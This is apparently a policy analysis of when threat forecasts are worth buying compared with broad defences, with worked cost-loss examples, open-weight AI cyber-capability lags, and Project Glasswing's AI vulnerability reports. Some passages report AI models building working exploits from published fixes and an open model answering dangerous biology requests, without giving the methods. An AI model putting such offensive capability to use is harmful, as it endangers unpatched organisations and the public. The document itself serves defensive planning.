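Secrets can also leak. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) describes how a group called Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the US National Security Agency. Several appeared to use previously unknown flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which protect companies and critical infrastructure. Attackers could now use the tools against users of those products, who had gone without a fix.

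The usual compromise for software is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and sets a date for publishing it, often about 90 days later, so that the maker can release a fix by then. The deadline discourages the maker from delaying. Attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and organisations with long backlogs will be slow to install the fix. If AI helped attackers break into 10% of unpatched organisations after an announcement instead of 5%, the break-even share in the example would rise from 60% to 80%.

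A fixed deadline is less suitable for a biological capability, because developing a vaccine or changing DNA screening can take much longer than 90 days. Evaluators could tell the model's developer, DNA suppliers and health agencies first, then publish the level of risk without the method. A prompt public warning is easier to justify for cyber capabilities, since most organisations can start hardening their systems at once.

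### False signals

Attackers can also plant information. Suppose the ministry hears which hospital the gang prefers, and can spend its budget without the gang knowing where. If the ministry spends the whole budget at that hospital, it loses 20 units when the tip is true and 80 when the gang planted it. This is better than an equal split only if the chance of a planted tip is below one in three. Spending three quarters there loses less if the tip was planted, and is better than an equal split as long as that chance is below about 41%.

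Even true information can mislead a defender. *Perfect information with potentially negative value* (1996) discusses a rumour from the Second World War that the Allies sometimes let Germany learn, correctly, that they would not bomb a particular target. The Germans supposedly drew wrong conclusions about the other targets and arranged their defences less effectively. Whether or not the story is true, a ministry would run a similar risk if it moved protection away from a hospital because criminals had promised to spare it.

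### When the correction is small

The adjustment depends mainly on how good the attacker's alternatives are. In the two-hospital game with visible protection, the adjustment disappears if the gang values its second choice at no more than a quarter of its first.

| Value of second choice, as a share of the first | Value of the report to the ministry |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 20 |
| 50% | 11.7 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
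| Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

Planners may not know whether an attacker will react to their defences. Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, find that learning this is generally worth more than learning which target the attacker prefers, because a defender should spread its budget against an attacker who reacts and concentrate it against one who does not. This result partly reflects their main model's assumption that an attacker who reacts values every target exactly as the defender does, which leaves the defender nothing to learn about that attacker's preferences. Learning the preferred target can be worth more if attackers who react are rare. Both kinds of information become worthless once the budget is large enough.

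Natural outbreaks and accidents need no correction for an adversary's reaction, because nobody is choosing a target in response to the defences. The choice between defending against a cyberattack and defending against a deliberate epidemic also needs little correction if different people would carry out the two attacks. A ransomware gang that meets better network security will not usually start working with biological viruses.

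How much a biological attacker's reaction reduces the value of a forecast depends on the attacker's materials and skills. A group that has obtained one pathogen with great difficulty can't easily switch when a government stockpiles the vaccine, so a forecast naming that pathogen keeps most of its value. A group that could build several viruses from synthetic DNA might choose one that the stockpile doesn't cover. If AI makes more of those alternatives practical, forecasting the group's first choice will become less useful, and DNA screening that covers all of them will become more useful.

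## How early and how reliable must a warning be?

Even when attackers cannot react to a forecast, it helps defenders only if it is reliable enough to act on and early enough to give them time. Weather forecasters have studied reliability since the early twentieth century with the cost-loss model, in which someone decides whether to pay for protection against an event that may not happen.

Let K be the cost of protection, L the loss if the event happens without it, and p the probability of the event. Protection costs K for certain, and going without it costs p × L on average. Protection is therefore worth paying for when p is greater than K/L. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives values of K/L from real decisions, such as about 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for road-gritting in winter. By the gritting figure, a council should grit its roads whenever the chance of ice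 is above 12.5%.

### Warnings or constant protection

Suppose a hospital group has a 10% chance each month of an attack that would cost it £200,000. An outside security team could prevent the loss for £10,000 a month. The group can hire the team every month, or only in months when an intelligence service warns of an attack.

The value of the warnings depends on two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of attacks that the service warns about. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of months without an attack in which it issues a warning anyway. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the expected expense of acting only on warnings. For one month, it comes to:

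E = K · [pH + (1 − p)F] + L · p(1 − H)

The first term is the cost of protection in every month with a warning, whether true or false. The second is the loss from attacks that come without a warning.

If H is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the group gets a correct warning in 8% of months, a false alarm in 9%, and an attack without warning in 2%. Its expected monthly expense, in thousands of pounds, is 10 × 0.17 + 200 × 0.02 = 5.7. The table compares this with the alternatives, and with the same choice when protection costs £2,000 a month.

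| Monthly expense (£ thousand) | Protection costs 10 | Protection costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 20 | 20 |
| Always protect | 10 | 2 |
| Protect after a warning | 5.7 | 4.34 |
| Protect after a perfect warning | 1 | 0.2 |

When protection costs £10,000, the warnings save the group £4,300 a month compared with constant protection, although more than half of them are false alarms. When protection costs £2,000, the same warnings are worthless, because the group does better by protecting itself all the time. The chance of an attack in a month without a warning is still 2.4%, so going unprotected that month would save £2,000 but lead to an average loss of about £4,800.

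At the lower price, the warnings would have to catch about 92% of attacks to be worth using, and even perfect ones would save only £1,800 a month. This is the main argument for cheap, broad hardening, because hardly any warning is good enough to justify going without protection that costs very little compared with the loss.

With these warnings, constant protection is best if it costs less than about £4,800 a month. Acting on warnings is best between £4,800 and about £94,000 a month, and above that the group should accept the risk. For a measure that lasts for years, the group can divide the price by the number of months it will last, so a £240,000 system that lasts ten years costs £2,000 a month.

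In practice, hardening seldom prevents the whole loss. If the £2,000 measure prevented only half of it, constant protection would still be slightly cheaper than acting on warnings, at £12,000 a month compared with £12,340, including the remaining losses.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Rare events need much more reliable warnings. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each month and the security team again costs £10,000. Never protecting would cost the group an average of £200 a month, while acting on the warnings would cost about £1,050, because nearly all of them would be false. Stephenson shows that acting on warnings is better than never protecting only if:

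H / F > [K / (L − K)] · [(1 − p) / p]

The right-hand side is about 53 here, but the warnings have a ratio of only 8. With a hit rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.5%.

Rare attacks can also be much more damaging, which again lowers how reliable a warning must be. If the loss were £20 million, never protecting would cost an average of £20,000 a month, constant protection £10,000, and acting on the original warnings only about £5,000. A ministry should therefore compare the cost of responding with the size of the loss before dismissing a source for raising many false alarms about epidemics.

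A planner who is especially worried about a very bad month should tolerate more false alarms. In one of Stephenson's examples, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A false-alarm rate of about 8% gives the lowest average expense, and the forecasts then catch about 47% of the events. A rate of 23% best limits losses in an exceptionally bad month, and the forecasts then catch about 75%.

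People may stop responding if too many warnings are false. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, makes the simple assumption that the share of people who comply equals the probability of the event at which forecasters start issuing warnings. Even if protection costs almost nothing, forecasters should then wait until that probability reaches about 58%, whereas they should warn at almost any probability if everyone always complied. Constant protection avoids this problem because nobody has to respond to a warning.

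A single alarm level also suits some users better than others. Richardson studied a European yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts helped many more users because each could choose their own threshold for acting. A cyber agency that publishes a probability with its warnings would likewise help both a bank that can act cheaply and a hospital that must cancel operations to take a system offline.

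### Warnings that come too late

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm. It must be longer than the time needed to put the defence in place, or the defender pays for protection and still suffers the loss. In the hospital group's original example, if only half of the correct warnings come early enough, acting on warnings costs £13,700 a month, compared with £10,000 for constant protection. The two costs are equal when about 73% of the correct warnings come early enough.

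Late warnings also affect the ministry that has to choose between broad hardening and a defence tailored to threat C or B. After a report of C from the analysts who are right 70% of the time, the probability of C is 0.778, and hardening averts 550 units. If the ministry has to rush the tailored defence, it may avert fewer than the planned 800 units when C comes. The ministry should choose it only if it still averts more than about 679:

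0.778 × 679 + 0.222 × 100 ≈ 550

The tailored defence can therefore lose only about 15% of its effect against C by being rushed. Suppose hardening is ready from the first day, the attack is equally likely on any day of the next year, and the tailored defence does nothing until it is complete. The ministry would then have to finish the tailored defence within about 53 days.

Waiting for better evidence can easily use up that time. A report from analysts who are right 60% of the time is worth 18 units if it leaves time to build the full defence. One from analysts who are right 70% of the time is worth 51 units if it arrives equally early. If it arrives so late that the defence must be rushed, it is worth more than 18 units only if the rushed defence averts at least about 721 units of harm, and it is worth nothing if the rushed defence averts 679 units or less.

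### The adaptation buffer

For AI-enabled threats, much of the lead time comes from the delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first open-weight model that matches it. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do, and may have access to the stronger model themselves. Restricting access can lengthen the buffer, but Toner argues that trying to prevent the spread of an ability indefinitely would be ineffective and highly invasive because costs are falling so quickly.

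In cyber security, the window between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones is about half a year. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3's score at 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but cautioned that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

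However, attackers did not have to wait until October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to hold back its parameters for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So the gap between the closed and open releases was probably closer to five months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated network attacks. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed model from February.

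AISI cautioned that these results could not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April. GLM-5.3's score suggests that open models nearly repeated it within five months.

The lag is shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates it at 93 days on 3 December, or 177 days for the best American open-weight model. There is less evidence on biology, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, and refused none of the potentially dangerous biology requests.

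Cautious cyber planners should count on four months, the low end of AISI's range. AISI published its Zero Energy results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so an organisation that then takes six weeks to approve the spending has about two months left for building.

The buffer may also be shorter than the lag between closed and open models. Some attackers already use illegally resold access to closed models, so they do not have to wait for an open one. Toner notes that a new technique could also suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. However, criminals need time to build tools around a new model, which gives defenders some extra time.

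Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of dangerous abilities, as Z.ai did for two weeks, and forecasters can identify those abilities sooner. Earlier identification is likely to be less reliable. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners create known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving meaningful help. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer did not find a significant benefit. The early start would still have helped any defence that takes years to build.

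### How long defences take

Large organisations can install a patch within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's automatic patching service typically reaches 90% of a company's devices in seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Many companies take weeks or months to fix a flaw, but even a slow schedule may fit within an adaptation buffer of several months. A company could therefore clear much of its backlog of patches after learning what the next open models will be able to do.

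Defenders have much less time to respond to any one new flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, but in tests by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview built its first working exploit from a Firefox fix in just under an hour.

The lead time can even be negative. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends them to users, and the median delay for the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied was 19 days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Even a perfect warning would not have let users install the fixes in time, so they would have had to rely on existing protections, such as limits on what a compromised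 computer can reach.

Old systems take much longer to replace than to patch. Xiao and colleagues note that many medical devices and industrial controls can be updated only at fixed times or by their manufacturers. Four months' notice would not have been enough to replace Windows XP across the British public sector. Microsoft announced years ahead that it would end support in April 2014, but many public bodies had not finished moving to newer systems by then, so the government paid about £5.5 million for another year of fixes.

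Training staff also takes years. When AISI grades the difficulty of its cyber tests, it assumes one to three years of experience for an apprentice and three to ten for a practitioner. A hospital can hire skilled people faster than it can train them, but after a public warning it would be competing for them with other organisations that had read the same warning.

Vaccines take a long time to develop and deliver, even in an emergency. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most adults took well into 2021. That was exceptionally fast, and the developers could build on years of research into related viruses. If a study found that AI helps beginners in a laboratory, vaccine makers would have even less to work with, because they would not know which virus to prepare for.

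### What can wait for a warning

Defenders can wait for a warning before putting a defence in place if the lead time is long enough to do so and the defence is too expensive to keep running without one. The table shows whether each defence meets these two conditions.

| Defence | Time to put in place | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring shifts, or disconnecting a useful system | Hours or days, if staff have prepared | Yes |
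| Multi-factor authentication and tested backups | Weeks or months | No, because they are cheap compared with the loss |
| Fast patching | About a week per patch, once the process exists | No, because attacks can start within hours |
| Replacing old systems | Months or years | No, because it takes longer than the buffer |
| Trained staff | Years | No, because training takes longer than the buffer |
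| Vaccine against a particular virus | About 11 months at COVID-19 speed | Only the final stages |

When a defence is too expensive to build just in case but would take too long to build after a warning, a planner can often divide the work into stages. Toner, for example, suggests investing early in vaccine production facilities that can quickly expand output and in drugs that work against many pathogens. The government would then pay for a particular vaccine only once it knew which virus it faced.

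In the C and B example, suppose a rushed defence against C would avert fewer than 679 units of loss, so that the 70% report has no value on its own, and suppose early design work would restore the full 800. The design work would also be worthless without the report, but the two together would raise the expected loss averted from 550 to 601 units. The ministry should therefore pay for both if their combined cost is less than 51 units.

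The later stages need a trigger. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observable events will make them reassess their plans, and prepare for plausible, serious scenarios without waiting for agreement on the probabilities. The trigger has to come early enough to complete the slowest remaining stage in time. If that stage takes nine months and open models are five months behind closed ones, a government that waits until a closed model has the dangerous ability will finish four months after open models have it too. It needs an earlier sign, such as a model completing half the steps of a simulated attack. An earlier trigger will cause more false alarms, so the government should use it first for stages that are cheap to start and easy to stop.

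## Why do warnings fail to produce defensive action?

Governments can receive an early and reliable warning and still fail to act on it, or act too late. This failure is called the warning-response gap. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), a study of how governments fail to prevent wars, Alexander George and Jane Holl argued that better warning is not enough, because leaders who take a warning seriously may have to make difficult decisions that they would rather put off. Their argument contradicts an assumption often made by people who design systems for predicting conflict, that more accurate forecasts will lead to earlier action.

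### Rival explanations

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, so no reorganisation can make analysts certain, and reforms meant to prevent the next failure decay over time. But Betts blamed most major failures on leaders' psychology, because leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or planning for the worst case, because leaders have no time for them or they create new problems.

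*Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) puts more weight on what the warnings contain. In January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence warned that the country was still vulnerable to a large disease outbreak. The same testimony covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. A leader can't tell from a list like that where to act first. Dahl argues that leaders need specific, credible information about a threat before anyone can expect them to respond, although they must also be willing to listen.

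Recipients may also believe and understand a warning but lack the incentive, authority or money to act. Elections are one source of bad incentives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

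A planner would spend money differently depending on why warnings fail. If warnings are ambiguous, the case is stronger for defences that work without them, and if they are too vague, for buying more detailed intelligence. If the recipients can't act, even perfect intelligence will achieve little until somebody gives them the means.

### Warnings before COVID-19

American officials had plenty of warning that a pandemic was possible. The outgoing Obama team and members of the incoming Trump administration rehearsed the response to a global flu outbreak together. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran an exercise about a new coronavirus. A month earlier, funding had ended for PREDICT, an American programme that looked for animal viruses that could infect people.

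The vagueness of a warning is a better excuse for lacking a tailored defence than for neglecting broad hardening. A vaccine maker could not have learned from any of these warnings which virus to prepare for, but buying masks and expanding testing did not require knowing the virus. The national stockpile had given out tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

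In January 2020 the evidence about COVID-19 was ambiguous. Chinese officials had held back early reports, American disease surveillance was missing low levels of spread, and on 23 January a briefer told President Trump that the virus did not appear very deadly. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that it spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu, but he still took no decisive action. Vague or ambiguous warnings don't explain that delay well. Trump's choices don't explain the whole failure either, since many American states and other countries also acted late. Dahl later wrote in Just Security that a warning has no value unless it reaches people who are willing to listen and act.

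Hindsight makes leaders who failed to act on a warning look more careless than they were, because people remember the warnings that came true. In the Atlantic Council's *US policymakers knew a pandemic was coming*, a specialist in strategic foresight concedes that policymakers hear so many alarms that they can't tell which one is real. A fair test of their judgement would also count the equally confident warnings about disasters that never happened.

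Dahl disputes that such failures are inevitable. He points out that American agencies shared information better in 2020 than before the September 2001 attacks, and that newer disease-tracking systems such as ProMED were among the first in the West to report the outbreak. Still, two cases support Betts's point that reforms decay. PREDICT lost its funding after ten years, and Canada's network for detecting outbreaks appears to have been inactive in the months before the pandemic.

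### Project Glasswing

Software flaws are a useful test of these explanations because a good flaw report is about as specific as a warning can be. It identifies the program and the fault, and often shows how to trigger it.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in their own software. The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May.

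| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

More than 90% of the flaws that people assessed were real, so the warnings were mostly sound, but maintainers had patched only 14% of those they had been told about. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Many reports were still within the 90 days that its policy gives maintainers before publication. Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. But part of the shortfall was real, because the reports added work for maintainers who already had too much. Several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. High- and critical-severity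 flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they need a different baseline. Coopersmith (2026) copied the totals for 22 May into a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
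| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week and received about 149 new reports a week. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports.

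The 90-day caveat no longer explains much of the shortfall in patches, because by November the period had ended for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Some of the rest may be false alarms, or real bugs that maintainers have good reason to leave alone, and Anthropic may not have counted every patch.

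VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower total of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to definitions. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, although a released patch protects only the users who install it. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which gives it a reason to be harsh on a competing source.

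VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding, so leaving most of the others unpatched for a while may have done little harm. But that count can't include flaws that are still secret, and the ledger lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. If other people keep finding the same flaws, attackers may find them too.

### Why capacity became the constraint

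AI has made finding a possible flaw much easier than deciding whether it matters. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he explains that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that better-written reports take longer. Confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix. He finds AI good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging whether they affect security.

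In November Stenberg said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed as low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). If each report takes a day, all 45 would take one person nine working weeks.

Those results look very different from the 94% of findings that Anthropic's outside reviewers judged to be valid. Curl is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, so it may have few serious flaws left to find. Reviewers and maintainers also apply different standards, and a reviewer can count a bug as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers could hardly ever reach that code. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had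 asked for everything. The company has the same shortage of people, and said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Organisations that own the affected software have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these customers fixing their own code. They had paid staff, the authority to change the software, and a direct interest in its safety. A hospital that relies on an open-source program shares that interest but usually lacks both the authority and the skill to fix the program, and the volunteer who maintains it may not have time. The comparison is rough, since nobody has published how many flaws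 the businesses left unpatched, but it suggests that the means to act matter more here than the quality of the warning.

Some funding has started to shift towards checking, disclosing and fixing flaws. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In November, GitHub and Microsoft described a pilot in which they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) argue for this in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. Checking reports before sending them saves maintainers the slowest part of the work.

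### Decades of "tech on the cheap"

Maintainers received more reports in a few months than they could handle, but many other organisations have known about their weaknesses for years. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 November 2026 that the country had "for decades" got away with "doing tech on the cheap", and that AI now lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses it has tolerated for too long. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the agency estimates that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, which suggests that many of them were already losing money because of weak security.

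O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, describes a ransomware attack that crippled the systems of Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. Auditors later found that the council had known since 2021–22 about many of the weaknesses the attackers used, but had never fixed them. More intelligence about attackers would not have helped much, because the council already had a list of what to repair.

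Underinvestment can be reasonable. Suppose replacing an old system costs £50,000 a year, and a successful attack through it would cost £1 million. Replacement is worth the money only if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 5%, so an organisation that put the chance at 3% was right to wait. If AI triples the chance to 9%, waiting becomes a mistake, but the organisation still has the budget and staff it had when it decided to wait.

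Ministers are trying to improve both the incentives and the means to act on warnings. A bill before Parliament would require regulated organisations, including Scottish health boards, to report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours, and give regulators stronger enforcement powers. Scotland's councils can now buy security monitoring through a shared £13 million arrangement, which should help those too small to run their own.

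### What the gap does to the value of a forecast

The earlier calculation of what a report is worth assumed that the ministry always acts on it. To include the warning-response gap, multiply the report's value by the chance that it leads to a finished defence:

Value in practice = EVSI × P(believed) × P(funded, if believed) × P(carried out in time, if funded)

The report from analysts who are right 70% of the time had an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of 51 units. Suppose there is a 70% chance that ministers believe it, a 50% chance that they then find the money, and a 50% chance that officials then finish the defence in time. These probabilities are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. The report is then worth 51 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 9 units, compared with 30 units from spending the analysts' fee on extra hardening.

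The comparison is a little unfair because hardening can also fail, as when the council in the Western Isles did not make repairs that needed no forecast. But extra hardening would still be the better purchase unless its chance of being completed was below about 30%. If hardening were always completed, the report would be worth more only if its chance of leading to a finished defence was above 59%. If all three steps were equally likely to succeed, each would need a probability of about 84%.

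A half-finished response can be worse than none. The figure of 9 units assumes that when a step fails, the ministry still has its broad hardening, which averts 550 units. Suppose instead that it has already moved the money to the defence tailored to threat C, which averts 800 units if C comes but only 400 if the work is unfinished. If it doesn't finish, the ministry does worse than if it had ignored the report. Under this assumption, the report's value falls from 9 units to about −12. A ministry that knows it finishes only half its projects on time would do better to leave the hardening in place than to act on the report.

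The three probabilities also show where to spend money. Doubling the chance of funding would double the report's value to about 18 units, while making ministers believe every report would raise it only to about 13.

### Agreeing the response in advance

Humanitarian agencies have tried to make warnings lead to action by deciding on the response in advance. They agree which forecast will trigger a payment, who will receive it and where the money will come from, so nobody has to persuade others to act or raise funds while a flood is approaching.

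In July 2020, after forecasts of severe flooding along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues surveyed households by phone about three months after the flood and compared recipients with similar households that had not received the money (*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, 2021). Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood. When surveyed, they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed on less costly terms.

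The agency did not choose the recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The study shows that an agency can turn a forecast into help within days. But its main comparison was with people who received no payment, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood instead of after it. The researchers did find a small extra benefit when the money arrived a day earlier, which suggests that speed matters.

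The method is harder to apply to AI-enabled threats. Flood forecasters can choose a trigger using decades of river levels, and everyone knows roughly what a flooded family needs, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks. Cyber security is probably the best place to start because some signals are clear and the right response is well known. A health ministry could agree now that if an open-weight model completes a particular simulated attack, hospitals will receive money already set aside to disconnect or replace their oldest systems. It could sign the contracts in advance and pay only if the trigger occurs.

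Suppose such an agreement raises the chance that ministers accept the report to 90%, because they have already approved the rule. The money is certain, and officials now have an 80% chance of finishing in time. The report's value rises from about 9 units to 51 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.8, or about 37, which is more than the 30 from extra hardening. The agreement is therefore worth up to about 28 units to the ministry, even though the analysts are no more accurate.

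Betts's doubts about remedies apply here too. A fixed trigger does not account for evidence its designers did not foresee, and a later government can cancel the fund, much as PREDICT lost its funding. False alarms are easier to accept if the response is useful anyway. Cash helps a poor family even if the river does not flood, and replacing a hospital's old computers prevents ordinary breakdowns. A ministry should be more cautious about automatic triggers for measures that are useless after a false alarm, such as a large order of one vaccine.

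### How capacity raises the value of later information

Better analysts are worth more when the ministry is more likely to act on their reports, and vice versa. The table shows what the ministry gains by replacing analysts who are right 70% of the time with ones who are right 80%.

| Chance that a report leads to a finished defence | Value of 70% analysts | Value of 80% analysts | Gain from better analysts |
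|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| 72% | 37 | 79 | 42 |
| 100% | 51 | 110 | 59 |

Improving analysts' forecasts is worth about four times as much to a ministry that follows through on 72% of warnings as to one that follows through on 17.5%. A ministry with a poor record of acting on warnings should therefore usually fix its own procedures before it pays for better forecasts.

The capacity to act on one report also remains useful for later ones. If the ministry commissions a similar report each year for five years, the advance agreement adds about 28 units each time, or 139 in total. Staff who know how to check and repair software can work through reports from any company or researcher. The benefit shrinks if the staff leave or the fund runs out, so the budget has to cover keeping both.

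Protective spending raises the value of information when it helps people act on what they learn, for example by paying maintainers to assess reports or by setting aside money for a response. Spending on better broad hardening, however, can make reports worthless.

Without that spending, open-source maintainers can receive more reports than they can assess. If a team can assess 20 reports a week and receives 150, another report helps only if it matters more than one of the 20 the team would otherwise assess. Predicting which flaws attackers will use can help the team choose. Without such predictions, extra money gets more flaws fixed if it goes to assessing reports, because finding more flaws just lengthens the queue.

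## When does early-detection infrastructure both inform and defend?

Leaders can easily put off acting on forecasts, because the predicted attacks may never come. An early-detection system uses permanent equipment and staff to find attacks or outbreaks that have already begun. Its alarms let a hospital isolate the first patients, or a security team shut out an intruder, before the damage spreads. Planners can use the same alarms to learn which threats are real and which defences need more money.

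### Adding up the two benefits

The yearly value of a detection system is:

Value = harm averted + gain from better later decisions − cost of false alarms − running cost

Suppose a government could run a disease-detection network for $40 million a year. Forecasters put the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak at about 0.3%. If such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and early detection averted 1% of that loss, early detection would be worth 0.003 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $30 million a year. Suppose also that each year the network's data on ordinary diseases save $25 million, for example by showing hospitals when to open extra winter beds, and false alarms cost $4 million.

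| What the government counts | Calculation ($ million a year) | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted only | 30 − 4 − 40 | −14 |
| Better decisions only | 25 − 4 − 40 | −19 |
| Both | 30 + 25 − 4 − 40 | 11 |

The country would gain from the network, but on these figures an emergency-planning department and a department that runs hospitals would each reject it. The government also has to avoid counting a benefit twice. If an alarm leads hospitals to free up beds for the outbreak itself, the saving is already included in the harm averted.

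The result depends heavily on whether officials act on the alarms. If they acted on only half of the true ones, the harm averted would fall to $15 million and the network would lose $4 million a year.

### What 12 days are worth

Early in an outbreak, infections tend to double at a steady rate. If they double every d days, a response that starts t days sooner begins with this fraction of the infections:

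Fraction = 2^(−t/d)

If infections double every four days, a response that starts 12 days (three doublings) earlier begins with an eighth as many infections, for example 1,000 instead of 8,000.

This assumes that officials act on the alarm at once, and as forcefully as they would have 12 days later. If their testing, isolation and contact tracing make the outbreak shrink, the final number of infections will also be eight times lower. If the response only slows the spread to a doubling every eight days, infections on any later date will be about 2.8 times lower. If nobody responds, the earlier alarm prevents no infections. Officials may also find it harder to justify closing schools at 1,000 infections than at 8,000.

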